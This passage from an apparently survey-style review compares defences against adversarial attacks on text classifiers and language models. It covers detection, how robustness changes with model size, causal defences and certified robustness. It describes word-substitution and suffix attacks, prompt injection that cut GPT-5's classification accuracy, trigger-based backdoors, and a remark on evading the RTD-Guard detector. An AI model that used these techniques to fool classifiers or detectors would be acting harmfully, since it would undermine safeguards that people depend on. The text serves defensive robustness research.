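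A false alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. If 100 of 10,000 reviews are attacks, the detector catches about 98 but also rejects 990 ordinary reviews. Zhu and colleagues used altered texts that other researchers had generated against an undefended BERT. An attacker who knew about the detector could run ELECTRA too and avoid any replacement it flags. Masking five words does little harm to a typical 44-word news item, but it could mask a quarter of a short sentence.

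### Whether larger models need a defence

Larger language models don't reliably resist these attacks on their own. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three families of models as classifiers and attacked them with word substitutions chosen using gradients. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | IMDB | SST-2 |
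|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.8% → 12.6% | 90.8% → 24.2% |
| T5 | 770 million | 90.5% → 15.4% | 87.4% → 5.3% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 91.2% → 31.0% | 96.6% → 22.5% |
| OPT | 125 million | 86.2% → 66.4% | 88.1% → 74.1% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 94.3% → 80.2% | 96.6% → 78.7% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 94.8% → 82.0% | 96.8% → 82.0% |
| Llama | 13 billion | 94.7% → 82.4% | 96.3% → 81.2% |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the smallest OPT model does far better than the largest T5, so model family seems to matter much more than size. However, the most likely explanation for OPT's high accuracy is that the gradient attack works poorly on it, and the high figures for Llama may have the same cause. Yang and colleagues measured 74.1% for the 125-million-parameter OPT model on SST-2, but when Wang and colleagues attacked the same model with TextFooler, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 4.6%. All 13 undefended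 models in Wang and colleagues' tests, with between 109 million and 494 million parameters, scored between 4.6% and 13.0% under TextFooler.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested a much wider range of model sizes. Its attacks add a string of mostly meaningless tokens to the end of a text instead of swapping words. On IMDB, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size helped more consistently once adversarial training began, because larger models needed fewer attacked examples to improve. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) also found that larger models gain more from adversarial training,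 though the training somewhat lowered accuracy on unattacked text.

The type of change also matters. *FLUKE* (2025) made small edits to mathematics problems and measured how often they disrupted Llama models of three sizes. For spelling changes, the rate was 10% at 8 billion parameters and 2% at both 70 billion and 405 billion. For negation, the rates were 22%, 17% and 18%. *FLUKE* did not search for edits that would make the models fail, so its results are evidence about typos more than about attackers.

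Some newer results conflict with this. *ZeroGAR* (2026) studied language models that classify items in a network, such as linked documents, from their text. Attacks on the text reduced the accuracy of systems built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 by over 22%, compared with 16% for a system built on an older model, Vicuna. This may be because models that understand text better rely on it more. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that, among models that score the quality of answers, one with three billion parameters was generally more robust than versions with one and eight billion.

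Large language models that classify from a prompt are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which adds an instruction to the text instead of substituting words. When *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tested this attack on sentiment classification, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 90.5% to 85.0%. Models that are better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow an attacker's. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) instead attacks such classifiers with rewordings that preserve the meaning. GPT-5 is now over a year old, and none of these tests shows how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to a determined search for synonyms that cause misclassification.

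### The same mechanism with and without a causal argument

Several causal defences do much the same thing as a non-causal one and differ mainly in the reason they give for it.

SAFER's bound is the total variation distance from the earlier discussion of front-door assumptions, calculated for random word swaps. Treat each randomly altered copy as a mediator m and the classifier's output on it as g(m). SAFER then computes

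Σₘ P(m | x) g(m)

which is the outer sum of the front-door formula. A defence that averages over paraphrases computes a sum of the same form, and FABE approximates one by searching for a good paraphrase. For security, what matters is who controls P(m | x). SAFER's designers chose it themselves and can calculate how far any permitted swap would shift it. Nobody can do that for a rewriter with seven billion parameters, so FABE has no certificate.

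CEBERT, the defence for hate speech, comes even closer to certified voting. Its back-door adjustment averages over the whole word list, so swapping one listed word for another cannot change the result. A classifier that predicted from the exact average would therefore have a guarantee against such swaps, equivalent to an overlap of 1 in SAFER. CEBERT's accuracy fell slightly under random swaps, so its predictions evidently still depend on which listed word appears. A classifier with the guarantee, however, could not distinguish a slur from a harmless word on the list. SAFER restricts each word's set to related words, partly to avoid this problem.

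CISS and AdvFooler both add Gaussian noise to internal representations, CISS to adjust for a confounder and AdvFooler to confuse the attacker. Only CISS also limits how far a word swap can move the representation, so only it has a robustness certificate.

Like PURE, Yu and colleagues' front-door method cleans up the representation of a text. It keeps what two copies of BERT's representations of the text have in common, whereas PURE discards what the representations of the text's words have in common. Yu and colleagues' classifier still reacted to the planted suffixes, and Wang and colleagues warn that the dominant direction, which PURE removes, might carry a key concept in legal texts.

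RTD-Guard and the successor to FABE both change a text and measure how much the classifier's output changes. The successor uses this measurement, which its paper calls an individual treatment effect, to choose a paraphrase, while RTD-Guard uses it to decide whether to reject the text. Zhu and colleagues call RTD-Guard's masking an intervention, though they draw no causal graph.

### Comparing the defences on the same terms

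Published figures for a single defence can vary more between papers than figures for different defences vary within one paper. SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB was 18 points lower in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used a longer list of substitutions, than in its developers' own tests. Three groups report certified accuracies on IMDB between 68.6% and 79.7% for training with interval bounds. A robust accuracy of 30% on SST-2 and a certified accuracy of 76% on IMDB are even harder to compare, because the data, the permitted changes and the kind of evidence all differ.

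The table therefore compares what each defence requires and offers instead of ranking the scores. It lists the causal defences first. Changes in clean accuracy are in percentage points, relative to the same kind of model without the defence.

| Defence | Attack tested | What it relies on | Guarantee | Extra work per text | Change in clean accuracy | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
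| FABE | Word, sentence and syntax triggers | Paraphrasing removes the trigger | None | Several paraphrases from a 7-billion-parameter model | Depends on how faithful the paraphrases are | Other trigger defences |
| *Causal Prompting* | Fixed altered texts | Corrected examples offset the model's bias | None | Up to 120 pieces of reasoning | −2 to +18 | Self-consistency |
| Yu and colleagues | Planted suffixes | Two copies of BERT share only causal content | None | Combining the text with others in its batch | Less than 1 | Ordinary fine-tuning, weight averaging |
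| CEBERT | Random swaps and misspellings | The word list covers what attackers change | None | Little, as most of the work is in training | −3 | TAVAT, RanMASK |
| CISS | Searched word swaps and other edits | Listed swaps keep the label | Yes, for listed swaps | 300 to 30,000 noisy copies to certify | About −2 on Yelp | Interval bounds, SAFER, Text-CRS, UniT |
| PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT | Searched word and character changes | Changed numbers resemble real attacks | None | None | −2 to +1 on SST-2 | CEBERT (TAVAT only) |
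| Interval bounds | Searched word swaps | Listed swaps keep the label | Yes, for listed swaps | Little | −8 on IMDB | CISS |
| SAFER | Searched word and character changes | Listed swaps keep the label | Yes, for listed swaps | Many altered copies | −0.3 on SST-2 | CISS |
| AdvFooler | Searched word and character changes | The attacker does not average scores | None | Half as much again | −1.5 on SST-2 | No causal defence |
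| PURE | Searched word and character changes | The dominant direction is mostly noise | None | A tenth more | −1.2 on SST-2 | No causal defence |
| TTSO++ | Searched word and character changes | Training at a high temperature | None | None | +0.2 on SST-2 | No causal defence |
| ATINTER | Searched word and character changes | A rewriter can undo typical edits | None | One rewrite | −0.4 on SST-2 | No causal defence |
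| RTD-Guard | Fixed attacked texts | Replaced words look out of place | None | One run of ELECTRA and one more query | Rejects 10% of clean texts at the tested setting | No causal defence |

The table leaves out methods that adjust for a recorded confounder, such as gender, or train on counterfactual rewrites, because their developers tested them against shifts in the data, not against attacks.

Only two causal defences, CEBERT and CISS, have been compared with non-causal defences on text whose words were changed at test time. Of these, only CISS was tested against attacks that searched for word changes that cause errors. It led in its developers' tests but mostly did not in other groups' comparisons.
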